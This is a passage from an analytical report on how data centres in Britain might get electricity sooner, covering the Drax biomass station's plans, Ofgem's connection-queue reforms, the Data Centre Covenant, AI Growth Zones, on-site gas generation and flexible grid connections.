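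Phase 2 would reduce the maximum power Drax could send the grid at times of high demand from 2,600 MW to 2,100 MW, or by about a fifth. Over a year, the grid need not receive less energy, because Drax could still deliver its 6 TWh and generate another 4.4 TWh for the data centre. The station would then produce 10.4 TWh, about 46 per cent of its maximum annual output.

The data centre would therefore undo much of the planned reduction in biomass burning. Argus Media calculated that 6 TWh is between 43 and 52 per cent of the station's recent annual output, implying a total of roughly 11.5 to 14 TWh. The new contract could cut that output by up to 8 TWh, and phase 2 would reverse more than half of that cut. The Stop Burning Trees Coalition argues in *Stop Drax, Stop Dirty Data Centres!* that the data centre would undermine the government's commitment to use Drax less.

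Shanks had told Parliament that Drax would not generate when renewable power was abundant. A unit directly supplying a data centre would run on windy days too, unless the data centre switched to the grid. Importing cheap wind power on those days would save wood, but the data centre would need the full import capacity and would have to pay the usual charges on the power it imported.

### Carbon dioxide from the pellets

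Phase 1's emissions depend on the mix of power stations that supply the grid. British grid electricity has recently caused around 125 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh on average, so a constant 100 MW would account for roughly 110,000 tonnes a year. The increase in emissions might be two or three times as large, because gas-fired stations often meet extra demand. Drax supplies some of the grid's power, but phase 1 would not depend on the station burning more wood.

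Phase 2 would be supplied directly from the power station. Scaling the campaigners' estimate for a 1,000 MW load down to 500 MW, the station would burn about 2.5 million tonnes of wood and emit 4.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Gas-fired stations would emit around 1.7 million tonnes to produce the same electricity.

Official statistics would record almost none of the 4.3 million tonnes as emissions from British power generation. Under international rules, the country where the trees grew counts the lost carbon when they are felled, so counting it again at the chimney would record it twice. Most of Drax's pellets come from North America. The emissions from making and transporting the pellets are separate, and the new contract limits them to 36.6 grams per megajoule of electricity, or 132 kilograms per MWh, which would allow up to 0.6 million tonnes a year for phase 2.

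The accounting rule prevents double counting, but it doesn't show whether burning the wood is good for the climate, which depends on what would otherwise have happened to the wood. Sawdust and small branches would have rotted or been burned elsewhere within a few years, so burning them at Drax adds little carbon to the air over a decade. If a mill uses a tree that would have kept growing, the carbon from burning it stays in the air until new trees absorb as much, which can take many decades. Supporters of biomass answer that a well-managed forest as a whole can grow as much wood each year as it loses, but the forest might have stored more carbon if its owner had cut less.

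Drax's *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027* estimates that the station will save around 4 million tonnes of emissions over the four years by replacing dirtier power stations. The estimate holds only if the carbon dioxide from burning the wood counts as zero or close to it, since generating 24 TWh from pellets would release more than 20 million tonnes. It also does not apply to phase 2, where the extra biomass power would serve a new customer instead of replacing gas on the grid.

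### Trust in the wood supply

The government says the wood is a by-product of forestry. In *Drax Power Station*, a written answer from February, Shanks (2026) describes it as sawmill residues and wood unsuitable for other uses, from forests managed to supply timber for houses and furniture. He also says Drax had received almost £6.5 billion in subsidies by the end of 2024.

Critics doubt that Drax has been honest about its sources. In another answer, *Drax Power*, Shanks (2026) says that Ofgem investigated the company in 2023 and 2024 and found that it had met the sustainability standards but had failed to report data accurately. In February 2026 a group of MPs asked the energy secretary to suspend the subsidy. Ambrose (2026), in *MPs call to halt Drax subsidy over sustainability doubts*, reports that court documents had shown senior executives privately questioning the accuracy of the company's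 public claims. Ofgem's finding supports Drax on the standards, but these rely on good records, which Ofgem found Drax lacked.

From April 2027, all the wood will have to come from sustainable sources, up from 70 per cent, and wood from primary or old-growth forests will not qualify for subsidy. If Drax breaks these rules, it can lose the subsidy on whole consignments. That threat is weaker for phase 2, because most of the electricity for phase 2 would earn no subsidy. The government could address this by making its consent conditional on every pellet the station burns meeting the same rules.

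With Phase 2, the station would also need about 70 per cent more pellets than it needs for the subsidised output alone. Drax said in September that it had arranged nearly all the outside supplies the station needs until March 2031, but it did not say whether these include any for a data centre.

### The station after March 2031

Drax has no subsidy contract beyond March 2031. If biomass power still costs about £160 per MWh to produce and sells for about £85, the station could make money only when prices are very high. That income might not cover the cost of keeping four large units in working order.

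A data centre would give Drax a steady income that did not depend on ministers. Supplying a constant 500 MW at £160 per MWh would bring in about £700 million a year. Sean, citing The Guardian, puts the current subsidy at roughly £2 million a day, or £730 million a year, and the new contract will roughly halve it. JPMorgan analysts wrote that the November announcement could raise expectations of the station running beyond 2031, according to Nexithon Technologies. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, told Bloomberg that the later phases would secure the station's future for "another 50 years".

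The present equipment seems unlikely to run for another fifty years, since most of the working units date from the 1970s and would be about a century old by then. Gardiner may have meant the site, where Drax is also considering other kinds of generation.

Shanks told Parliament in 2025 that burning biomass without capturing the carbon dioxide is "not a long-term solution". The government has ordered a review of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, including biomass power stations that capture their emissions and store them underground. Drax wants to build such a system and says it could work well alongside a data centre, but the preliminary terms of the subsidy contract did not require Drax to build one. Capturing carbon dioxide also uses energy, so Drax would have less electricity to sell from each unit.

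The end of the subsidy also makes phase 2 harder to finance. A tenant that signed a 15-year lease in 2029 would rely on the station until 2044, and for 13 of those years its payments might have to cover most of the cost of keeping the station open. The tenant would want proof that Drax could supply the power for that long, while Drax would want the tenant's commitment before spending heavily on old units. A full right to import from the grid would reassure the tenant, because the data centre could then keep running after the power station closed.

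The government's consent matters less over that longer period. The CfD ends at most three years after phase 2 is due to begin, and from April 2031 Drax would no longer need permission under it to divert power. If ministers refused or delayed consent, Drax could wait until then to start direct supply. The contract's rules on wood would expire on the same day, so unless the government replaced them, a biomass-powered data centre could face looser standards after 2031.

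## How the queue rules are being changed for data centres

While Drax seeks the right to import its first 100 MW, Ofgem and the government are changing the rules for nearly every data centre in the demand queue. To keep their places, developers may soon have to put up tens of millions of pounds and show that they have a customer. Ministers also want to move the projects they consider most important ahead of the others. Most of these measures were still proposals in early December 2026, and few of them would lead to new lines or substations.

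The three parts of Ofgem's programme are meant to drive out weak projects (Curate), prioritise strategic ones (Plan), and find quicker ways to build and run connections (Connect). The government leads on Plan and has two related policies, the AI Growth Zones and the Data Centre Covenant.

| Measure | Main effect | Who decides | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment fee (Curate) | Removes weak projects | Ofgem | Proposed |
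| Evidence of progress (Curate) | Removes weak projects | Ofgem | Proposed |
| Priority for strategic projects (Plan and the covenant) | Reorders the queue | Government | Promised, without published criteria |
| AI Growth Zones | Reorder the queue and cut some bills | Government | Five zones chosen |
| New ways to build connections (Connect) | Could add capacity | Ofgem | In development |

Changing the industry's rulebook can take years, but the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers and Ofgem do so more quickly until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). They can also use the act to alter existing connection agreements, so the new rules could apply to developers who signed long ago.

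### The commitment fee

The fee Ofgem proposed in its consultation of 29 July 2026 is a refundable deposit. A developer would post the full amount when it accepted a connection offer, as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a bond, and would get it back when the site was energised. A developer that abandoned the project or switched to another use would lose the whole deposit, and one that reduced its capacity would lose the share for the megawatts it gave up. Forfeited money would go towards lowering transmission charges for consumers.

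The fee would apply to data centres of 40 MW or more that connect to the transmission network, or that connect to a local network but affect the transmission network. Projects above 40 MW make up 99 per cent of the data centre capacity in the queue.

Ofgem proposes to set the fee at between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of the average building cost of £9.5 million per megawatt. The developer of a 100 MW project would have to deposit between £23.75 million and £71.25 million. If every project above the threshold stayed in the queue, developers would have to provide between £17 billion and £51 billion in total, so many would presumably leave.

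The deposits Ofgem cites from other countries are much lower, at €40,000 per megawatt in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and about $70,000 at a utility in the US state of Georgia. Even the lowest British figure, £237,500, is more than four times any of these. Ofgem understands that the Spanish deposit has had little effect on the queue there, which is an argument for a higher one, although the rules on when developers lose their money also differ.

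British developers already post security for their connection works. In a sample of 19 data centres, Ofgem found that the security required under the present method ranges from 0.9 to 46 per cent of the building cost, with a median of 7.9 per cent, or £75 million for a 100 MW project. A separate industry proposal, CMP417, would apply the rules for generators to electricity consumers and reduce the initial security to an average of 0.2 per cent, or £1.9 million. If Ofgem approves both changes, a typical data centre might have to put up less money in total than now.

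The developer could still lose more by quitting before work on the connection begins, because it would lose the entire commitment fee, whereas it should lose little of the present security.

### What the fee would cost a genuine project

Ofgem tested the fee on an imaginary 100 MW data centre whose developer deposits cash at the end of 2026. The table gives the project's net present value, which is what its future income is worth today after subtracting its costs and the return investors require.

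| Connection year | No fee | 2.5% fee | 7.5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £210 million | £205 million | £192 million |
| 2032 | £163 million | £153 million | £131 million |
| 2035 | £127 million | £113 million | £84 million |

The project's annual rate of return falls by at most 1.7 percentage points, from 14.7 to 13 per cent, and Ofgem concludes that the fee would not materially affect viable projects. This conclusion is hard to accept for a 2035 connection, because the higher fee removes a third of the project's value. The developer gets its £71 million back, but has to do without it for more than eight years.

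Cash is the most expensive way to provide the deposit. If a bank charged 1 or 2 per cent a year for a letter of credit, the developer of a 100 MW project would pay about £240,000 to £1.4 million annually. Large companies could probably get such terms easily, but a small developer might have to give its bank cash as security, and would then be little better off.

The fee would therefore be hardest on small developers with late connection dates. Some dates are late because the network company has to build something first, and any further delay by the company would tie up the developer's money for longer. Ofgem expects other projects to connect sooner as weak ones leave the queue, which could offset some of the cost.

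### Why Ofgem chose a lump sum

Ofgem first asked the industry about a fee in February 2026. Of 120 respondents, 76 supported one, 14 opposed it and 30 gave no view. But only 18 backed the lump sum that Ofgem later chose, while 31 favoured returning the deposit in stages as a project progressed and 36 favoured a deposit that grew over time. Some respondents supported more than one design.

Ofgem scored each design out of five on four criteria. The lump sum scored 16, the growing deposit 14 and the staged return 13. The lump sum led only because it is simpler to administer. Each design scored 11 in total on the other three criteria, which measure how well it deters weak projects, encourages them to leave and keeps good ones moving.

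The lump sum's main weakness is that once developers have posted it, they have little reason to withdraw a failing project. Withdrawing would mean losing the deposit, so a developer might stay in the queue and hope for a buyer. A growing deposit would force the developer to reconsider at each increase.

The lump sum should prompt the most developers to leave the queue just before it takes effect, because until then they could leave without paying the fee. Early departures avoid the most unnecessary work. Developers who had already signed an offer under the reformed system would have three months after the start date to post the deposit. Projects within six months of being energised would be exempt.

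Ofgem has not decided whether developers who leave the queue because of the fee should get their other cancellation charges back. Refunding those charges would encourage more developers to leave, but other customers might then have to pay for work already done.

### Proof of a customer, equipment and money

A well-funded speculator could afford the deposit, so Ofgem also proposes three new progress checks for data centres with at least 10 MW of computing equipment. This lower threshold would give developers less reason to split one large project into several of 39 MW, since each would still have to pass the checks.

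| Stage | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Soon after accepting the offer | A non-binding agreement with a future user, or evidence that it will run the data centre itself |
| During development | A firm order for transformers, switchgear or similar equipment |
| Before committing to build | An investment-grade credit rating or guaranteed financial support, an independent certificate for the design and, if it will let or sell the site, a binding customer contract |

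A project that missed a deadline or gave false evidence could lose its place in the queue. Developers who had already signed offers under the reformed system would get an extra six months for any check that was due.

Respondents to the February questions warned that the customer test could be circular, because customers want a connection date before they sign and the developer could not keep its date without a customer. Ofgem's answer is to accept a non-binding agreement at first and ask for a contract only at the last check.

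Ofgem is inclined to require a customer contract for at least 20 per cent of the computing capacity for at least one year. A 100 MW project would need a customer for 20 MW. This is a modest requirement for a building that costs £950 million, and lenders would normally want much more. Ofgem also considered 50 per cent, but thought it might be too hard for data centres that rent space to many smaller customers.

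The customer test would have done nothing for Loughton, which had a customer and was waiting for the network.

### Responses and the decision still to come

The trade body techUK called the reforms urgent in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026). It considers the queue arguably the most significant barrier to data centres. Its support is unsurprising, since many of its members want to build and operate data centres, and speculative projects hold them up.

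Lawyers who advise developers were more worried. Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) predicts that the proposals will probably become an "outright cull" and questions how data centres that are viable will fare. Another law firm, Walker Morris (2026), says developers face uncertainty until Ofgem decides. National Grid's local network business said in *Latest Ofgem Consultation launches, July 2026* that it would respond to the consultation, and urged developers to do the same.

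The consultation closed on 16 September. Ofgem promised a decision later in 2026 and plans to publish the responses with it. On 20 November Anthony at GridteamAI still described the fee as a proposal. Ofgem's director general for infrastructure presented the new queue figures to a parliamentary committee on 7 December, according to Campbell, but Ofgem does not appear to have announced a decision with them.

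### The Data Centre Covenant

The government published its covenant on 28 October 2026 with the Autumn Budget. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, describes the Budget package as an attempt to speed up building while keeping local communities on side. Its tests are voluntary for most data centres, but a "strategic" one has to meet them to get extra help from the government. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five:

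1. Electricity bills: the data centre should cover the energy costs it creates and make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity it requests.
2. Local communities: a strategic developer should agree a plan for substantial local investment, in proportion to the size of the site.
3. The environment: a new data centre should use little public water, supply waste heat to neighbours where practical, and need no more than 30 per cent extra electricity for cooling and other overheads.
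4. Jobs: the developer should provide lasting work and paid apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers.
5. Security: the data centre should strengthen Britain's security.

In return, a "ministerial control centre" would speed up planning and access to power, according to *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026). The control centre could reserve grid connections for strategic projects and allocate them extra power capacity. Clark and colleagues add that "exceptionally strategic" data centres could generate electricity on site, for example with gas turbines, while waiting for a grid connection.

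Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out that the covenant does not define "strategic". A developer can therefore design its site to meet all five tests without knowing whether it will qualify for help. "Substantial" local investment is also vague, and a developer could spend months negotiating with a council over what it means. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that uncertainty over the conditions could complicate investment.

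Whatever definition the government adopts, ministers will choose the projects. The law firm Burges Salmon considers this a significant change for developers, who are used to dealing with NESO and Ofgem. Unlike network engineers, ministers can weigh national security and regional jobs. But large companies may find it easier than small ones to make their case to ministers.

Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". According to BusinessGreen's *British Datacentre Covenant* (2026), it also raised fears among campaigners of more fossil fuel generation. The permission for temporary gas turbines supports that concern, particularly if a late connection keeps them running for years.

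### AI Growth Zones

The UK government has designated five AI Growth Zones, places that could support data centres of more than 500 MW. Its *Delivering AI Growth Zones* describes them as a way to deal with slow planning, delays in getting power and high operating costs.

*Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027*, Drax's summary for its business customers, describes two ways the government plans to find grid capacity for data centres in certain zones. One would reserve capacity for a zone. The other would give projects in a zone priority when another project leaves the queue. A new Connections Accelerator Service would provide engineering support for important projects.

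These priority rules could take away much of what ordinary developers hope to gain from the commitment fee. Suppose the fee persuades a speculative 500 MW project to give up its place at a substation, and a 100 MW data centre is next in line. If a growth zone can use the same capacity, it may get all 500 MW, and the data centre would still have to wait for the same reinforcement.

Energy UK, a trade body for energy companies, told a parliamentary committee in its *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) that giving data centres priority could divert resources from connecting renewable generation and other consumers. For example, a factory replacing its gas boilers might lose its place in the queue to a data centre that ministers preferred.

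The electricity discounts are due to start in 2027 and cover zones in Scotland, Cumbria and the north-east of England, according to CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*. If data centres in Scotland reduce payments to idle wind farms by more than the discounts cost, other customers gain. Otherwise, those customers or taxpayers have to cover the difference.

Drax might not have received the discount even if the government had accepted the York and North Yorkshire bid, because its site is outside all three areas. Losing the reserved grid capacity was probably more serious.

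### Building more capacity

Removing and reordering projects in the queue can make better use of the existing network, but lines that are already full still need to be reinforced. Connect is the part of Ofgem's programme most likely to help with this. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power* divides Connect into rules on who builds and owns the equipment and rules on how large users draw power once connected.

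Walker Morris mentions a new independent transmission licence, which could allow companies other than the existing owners to build parts of the high-voltage network. Developers might also build their own links to a substation, and a developer with money and a good contractor could finish sooner than a network company with hundreds of other projects.

However, private builders would need the same scarce transformers and specialist crews. A developer's own link also would not fix a shortage on the wider network, like the one at Loughton.

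Wider use of non-firm connections could help sooner, because a data centre that accepts cuts to its power supply during the busiest hours might not have to wait for grid reinforcement.

### Who pays, and whether bills rise

Electricity customers in general now pay for most reinforcement of the wider network, but under the covenant, data centres are asked to cover "any energy costs they create". HM Treasury does not explain how to calculate one data centre's share of the cost of a line that serves many users.

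The government argues that data centres can lower other people's bills by sharing the energy system's fixed costs, such as maintaining the lines. This is possible, but depends on how much new equipment they need. Suppose fixed costs are £12 billion a year and customers use 300 million MWh, so each MWh carries £40 of them. If data centres add 30 million MWh and need no new equipment, that share falls to about £36. If they need equipment that adds more than £1.2 billion a year to fixed costs, the share rises above £40.

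| Extra network cost caused by data centres | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| None | £36.40 |
| £1.2 billion a year | £40.00 |
| £2 billion a year | £42.40 |

In this example, everyone gains if the new data centres add less than £1.2 billion a year to the cost of the network. They are more likely to stay below that figure in places with spare capacity. If they all went to places where the network was full, other customers could pay more.

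The price of electricity itself could also rise, because extra demand means that gas-fired power stations have to run more often, and they tend to cost more to run than wind or nuclear power. Campbell argues that building even a fraction of the projects in the queue would place a huge burden on energy supplies. HM Treasury says only that new demand "may help" to spread costs as renewable generation grows.

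Neither side estimates the effect on the average household bill. Langford (2026) argues in *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* that the covenant will deliver value only if energy suppliers, developers and operators plan together. Langford works for an energy supplier, which would benefit from being involved, but earlier planning could help data centres choose sites where they would add little to network costs.

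The commitment fee should reduce what the public pays to reinforce the grid for data centres that never open. It could do this even if it raised little money, by prompting developers to leave the queue before the fee begins. Those developers would pay nothing, and network companies could stop planning for their projects.

### What the changes mean for Drax

Drax says its plan fits the covenant. The first phase could plausibly pass the bills test, since reusing the site's equipment should reduce the need for new works. The community fund that Drax and Brookfield intend to set up could become the local investment plan. The later phases are harder to reconcile with the environmental test because they would run on wood.

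Passing the tests would still not make the project strategic. The government rejected the site's growth zone bid weeks before it published the covenant. Ministers could use different criteria for the covenant from those they used for growth zones, but Drax has not announced that they have given the project priority.

The commitment fee would very probably apply to the first phase. Under Ofgem's proposal, a site that combines a data centre with a generator would pay for the data centre's share, and changing an existing contract would not avoid the fee. The deposit of £23.75 million to £71.25 million would be about 1 to 3 per cent of the £2.5 billion investment. At the 10.95 per cent return that Ofgem assumes investors require, tying up that money for a year would cost £2.6 million to £7.8 million.

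The partners could afford the deposit for the first phase. If the second phase needed the right to import 500 MW as backup, its deposit would be between £119 million and £356 million. The upper figure is about 12 per cent of Drax's market value, so Brookfield and Qai would probably have to provide much of it.

A faster queue would make an early connection less valuable. Based on Ofgem's figures for the hypothetical 100 MW data centre, connecting in 2029 instead of 2035 is worth roughly £83 million without a fee. If reform brought a rival's connection forward from 2035 to 2032, that advantage would fall to about £47 million. The highest proposed fee would raise it to about £61 million, because the rival would have to leave its deposit in place for three years longer.

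Some of the changes could also help Drax. It still needs an import contract, and NESO might be able to offer one with fewer conditions if speculative projects nearby gave up their places. The first phase could also open before the reforms make much difference elsewhere, since developers who get an earlier connection date will still have to build their connections. By around 2031, when the later phases are ready, Drax may have to compete for tenants with growth zones that have reserved grid capacity and cheaper electricity.

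## Other ways to get power sooner

Drax is one of many companies trying to supply a data centre sooner than an ordinary new grid connection would allow. Owners of other power station sites are offering them to developers, and some developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas. Ofgem is studying connections that could open early if the customer agrees to use less power when the network is strained. Gas is probably the quickest of these options in Britain, but a data centre running on it would emit about three times as much carbon dioxide as one using average grid electricity.

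### Other power station sites

At Didcot in Oxfordshire, the German energy company RWE has already sold a data centre project on the site of a coal-fired power station demolished between 2014 and 2020. The buyer is an unnamed hyperscaler (a very large cloud company), according to BeBeez's *RWE completes sale of planned Didcot Data Campus in Oxfordshire, UK* (2025). Page writes in *Power, Land and AI*, an article for RWE, that the buyer received land, planning consent and a grid connection, and plans four data centre buildings.

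Steitz and Käckenhoff reported for Reuters that RWE sold the project for €225 million more than its value in the company's accounts. BeBeez reported that the sale price itself was about €225 million. Either way, the buyer paid more than €200 million for a site without a finished data centre.

The old station's equipment was not enough for the data centres and 650 MW of batteries that will connect at Didcot, so National Grid is extending the substation beside it. The extension adds three large transformers, three new bays (the places where circuits join the busbars) and a separate 132,000-volt facility. National Grid does not name the data centres, so they may or may not include the hyperscaler's.

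Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, Britain's last coal-fired station, could export about 2,000 MW until it closed in September 2024. Its owner, Uniper, has applied for a new 720 MW connection to support data centres there, according to Baxtel, a data centre directory. The new application suggests that the station's old export rights do not carry over to a data centre. No developer has come forward publicly. Demolition of the northern part of the site will last until about 2030, but in May 2026 the council agreed to allow data centres on the southern part, where building could start sooner.

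The plan for Cottam, another closed coal station in Nottinghamshire, is larger and further off. The property company Tritax, the French energy company EDF and the American reactor company Holtec want to build a 1 GW data centre there. East Midlands Combined County Authority's *Former Cottam power station to become UK’s first nuclear-powered data centre* puts the cost at £11 billion. The partners expect the existing grid connections to save time and money, but they were still studying whether the plan was feasible when CoStar News (2025) reported it. The electricity would come from Holtec's SMR-300, a small nuclear reactor. None is operating yet, so this is not a quick way to get power.

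The owners of Wilton International, a working chemical complex on Teesside, also hope its power plants, water and grid connection will attract an AI campus, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI gold rush transforms dormant British industrial sites into powered land* (2026).

No owner of these sites has publicly turned an old right to export power into a right to import it. The consultancy SLR warns in *Unlocking latent grid value* that some newer generation and battery connections allow only exports, and that engineers may have to redesign the equipment for a large consumer. Drax has an advantage over Ratcliffe and Cottam because its station is still running and has a live connection agreement to amend, but NESO would have to study the extra load.

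Battery developers have found the substations easier to reuse. In *Battery storage is plugging in at a third of Britain’s retired coal power sites*, the think tank Ember identified batteries connecting at substations that once served coal stations. Four of these projects are operating, with a combined capacity of 900 MW, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *From coal to batteries* (2026). Another six are under construction and eight have planning permission.

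The largest of these batteries, at Thorpe Marsh in South Yorkshire, received planning permission in January 2025 and should start operating in the third quarter of 2027. At 1,450 MW, it could draw more than 14 times as much power as Drax's first phase. But a connection that is good enough for a battery may not suit a data centre.

### How many sites could follow

Britain has retired or converted 49 coal stations since 1990. Of these, 18 have battery projects, 27 have gone to other uses such as housing, business parks, gas plants and data centres, and four have no disclosed plans, according to Ember's breakdown in *Britain's Retired Coal Power Plants Set to Host 6.8 GW of Battery Storage* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

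Those four, plus Didcot, Ratcliffe and Cottam, make seven candidates besides Drax. A battery does not rule out a data centre, since Drax has a battery next door. Thirteen of the 18 battery projects connect to the transmission network. Adding their sites would raise the total to about 20, or 19 if they include Didcot, which is already counted. Some of the 20 will lack land, fibre-optic lines or room on the surrounding network.

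Twenty sites hosting 100 MW each would double Britain's present data centre capacity. They would provide half of the 4 GW the government wants to add by 2030, but less than 3 per cent of what is in the queue. A few campuses as big as those planned at Ratcliffe and Cottam would raise the total considerably, though larger loads are more likely to need reinforcement elsewhere on the network.

Working gas and nuclear stations could add to the list. They could also supply a data centre directly, as Drax hopes to do in its later phases, but Page says Britain has "less than a handful" of such schemes because the rules are complicated. Across Europe, RWE's *energised Land* programme covers 30 sites, with about ten under development and 3 GW of grid capacity "applied or secured". The 3 GW includes applications as well as contracts, so the capacity available to customers could be much smaller.

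In April 2026, responding to the consultation on strategic demand, Uniper told the government that closeness to existing connection sites should count when officials decide which projects to prioritise. Uniper would benefit from this at Ratcliffe, but the suggestion is reasonable where a nearby substation reduces the work needed.

Developers elsewhere may save some of the same construction time by building their own links to the grid. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) cites Irish projects that finished 11 months sooner and cost about 20 per cent less when the customer did the work. The time saved is useful, but small compared with a wait of several years for reinforcement.

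### Generating electricity from gas

A developer can avoid that wait by generating electricity from gas on site, with engines, turbines or fuel cells. A site with no grid connection needs spare generators, because nothing else can take over when one fails. More often, developers say they will run the data centre on gas until its grid connection is ready, then switch to the grid and keep the generators as backup.

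A new gas connection typically takes six months to two years and is usually ready before the data centre, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The generators may take longer because, since 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines have had several years of orders to fill. This is one reason to choose smaller engines. National Gas, which owns Britain's high-pressure gas pipelines, advertises its connections as a way for data centre developers to "bypass grid delays".

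Many developers have at least enquired about gas connections. Ofgem counted about 117 active cases in June 2026, from first enquiries to formal applications, mostly on local gas networks. It attributed the rise in cases mainly to data centres. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner gives a narrower count of about 46 applications in progress.

Seven data centres have secured connections for a total of 15.4 TWh of gas. *Pipe dream* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) treats this as a year's supply and estimates that it could produce 6 to 8 TWh of electricity. If they ran all year, the seven sites would average roughly 100 to 125 MW each, about the size of Drax's first phase. Some may want the gas only for backup and would then burn far less.

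Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner does not name the seven. One developer, Curtis Hall, has publicly proposed a temporary gas plant for a data centre campus in Cardiff, according to DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center campus*. At 49.9 MW, the plant would be just too small to need the Welsh government's approval.

Gas can also be cheaper than grid power. If gas costs £35 per MWh and the engines turn 45 per cent of its energy into electricity, the fuel for each MWh of electricity costs £78. A carbon price of £60 a tonne would add about £24, for a total of £102. The developer also has to buy and maintain the engines, but very large British users recently paid £218 per MWh for electricity. But the gas price could rise sharply, and Britain depends increasingly on imports. According to a government factsheet cited by Anthony at GridteamAI, North Sea production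 in 2025 was 75 per cent below its peak.

### The climate objection to gas

Gas engines supplying a constant 100 MW load would emit between 320,000 and 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 110,000 tonnes for the same power at the grid's average emissions rate. The gap is smaller in the short run, when gas-fired stations would supply much of the extra grid power. But the grid should get cleaner as wind and solar power grow, while a gas engine's emissions per MWh will stay much the same.

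The seven secured connections could affect national targets. One of NESO's two pathways to clean power in 2030 allows 18.1 TWh of electricity from gas plants without carbon capture. Full use of the seven connections would equal between a third and just over two-fifths of that.

Some of this gas might not count towards the target. Anthony at GridteamAI points out that the government's method includes ordinary generators that businesses run for themselves, but leaves out most combined heat and power plants, which use their waste heat. A data centre that used its engines' heat, for example to drive its cooling, might therefore be left out even though it burned just as much gas.

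People living nearby have more immediate concerns about noise and air pollution. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, despite strong local opposition. Few British developers could expect to run a large plant for that long without a permit.

Developers reply that the gas is temporary and that they could later switch to biomethane or hydrogen. National Gas plans a 1,500-mile hydrogen network called Project Union, partly using its existing pipelines. That network is still a plan, so a developer who needs power in 2028 would almost certainly start with ordinary gas.

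How long a data centre burns gas depends on when its grid connection arrives. A 100 MW site would emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide in three years on gas, and every delay to the connection would add to that. The government's covenant would let some strategic data centres generate power while they wait. A developer could also be tempted to keep generating after the connection arrives, because once it has paid for the engines, running them would save money for as long as gas power costs less than grid power. A planning condition with a fixed end date would be more reliable than a developer's stated intention to stop.

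### Connecting early by agreeing to use less

A flexible, or non-firm, connection can also bring grid power sooner. National Grid says the existing network often has room for new data centres that can briefly cut their power use when demand peaks.

In the earlier example of a substation with four transformers, a ready 100 MW data centre had to wait five years for a fifth transformer because the planned load was 50 MW over the safe limit. With a flexible connection, it could open after two years, when its own cable and switchgear were finished. If a transformer failed at the busiest time of year, the data centre would have to cut its load by 50 MW. It could use its full 100 MW at all other times, because four working transformers can carry 1,200 MW.

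Ofgem is looking at a version of this called an N-1 connection, after the engineers' term for a network with one component out of service. It would be an exception to the usual rule that the network must cope with a single failure. Ofgem is also exploring broader use of ramped connections, which could open before the network company finishes the wider works.

Cuts would cost little if they were rare. A 100 MW data centre that reduced its load by 30 per cent for 50 hours a year would lose 0.17 per cent of its annual computing. If it had to recover £500 million a year for its buildings and chips, as in the earlier estimate for Drax, the lost computing would be worth less than £1 million a year.

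Lenders worry more about not knowing how often the cuts will happen. Ofgem may introduce mandatory cuts as a last resort when the electricity system is under stress, but it expects its analysis to give a range for how often they would happen, not a fixed number. Developers have told Ofgem that flexible connections should stay voluntary and lead to a normal connection later. Some network companies are reluctant to negotiate special terms, partly because they have so many enquiries and because other customers might call it discrimination.

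Developers told Ofgem that a site training AI models may be able to pause more easily than one running cloud services for businesses.

### The Emerald AI trial in London

National Grid and Emerald AI, an American software company, tested how quickly AI chips can reduce their power use. Over five days in December 2025, they sent more than 200 simulated grid events to a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at a London data centre run by Nebius, a cloud company. Emerald AI's software adjusted the chips' power use in response, while the most important jobs continued as normal.

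The software met the requested power level every time, with cuts of up to 40 per cent, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. In a simulated emergency, the cluster reduced its load by 30 per cent in about 30 seconds. Other tests covered the surge in household demand at half-time in football matches, and reductions lasting up to 10 hours, which the grid might need during a long spell of low wind.

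A 30-second response is fast enough for many network problems, because a transformer can usually carry a modest overload for several minutes. Longer reductions would help on winter evenings when power is scarce. But a 40 per cent cut would not be quite enough in the substation example, where the data centre had to halve its load. The data centre would need batteries or backup generators for the other 10 MW.

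National Grid also claims that AI data centres could give more than 2 GW back to the grid when needed, out of the 6 GW it expects by 2030. The trial is limited evidence for this because it used only 96 chips. At the power use of a typical Blackwell rack, they would draw about 170 kilowatts, so a 40 per cent cut would save less than 70 kilowatts, roughly 30,000 times less than the national figure.

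The claim also assumes that the data centres would run close to full power. Cutting actual use by 40 per cent across all 6 GW would save 2 GW only if the data centres were running at 83 per cent of capacity. British data centres now use less than half their capacity on average. At 45 per cent, the same cut would save about 1.1 GW. AI sites should use more of their capacity than older ones, but some of the 6 GW will serve banks, hospitals and other customers that cannot easily reduce their use.

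Paying customers' jobs might also be harder to slow down than the jobs in the trial. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, called the trial jobs "realistic AI workloads", which suggests that at least some were test jobs. A company that rents thousands of chips to train a model may refuse to let the operator slow them, or ask for a lower price in return. National Grid and Nvidia, which took part in the trial, have both invested in Emerald AI.

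In an earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of 256 chips by 25 per cent for three hours, which makes the London results more convincing. The partners want to apply the London results at Aurora, an Nvidia site in Virginia with a capacity of nearly 100 MW. A good record there would be much stronger evidence for a project the size of Drax's first phase.

### Comparing the routes

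A developer can combine these routes, for example by starting on gas power at an old power station site and later taking a flexible grid connection. The emissions in the table are for a constant 100 MW load over a year.

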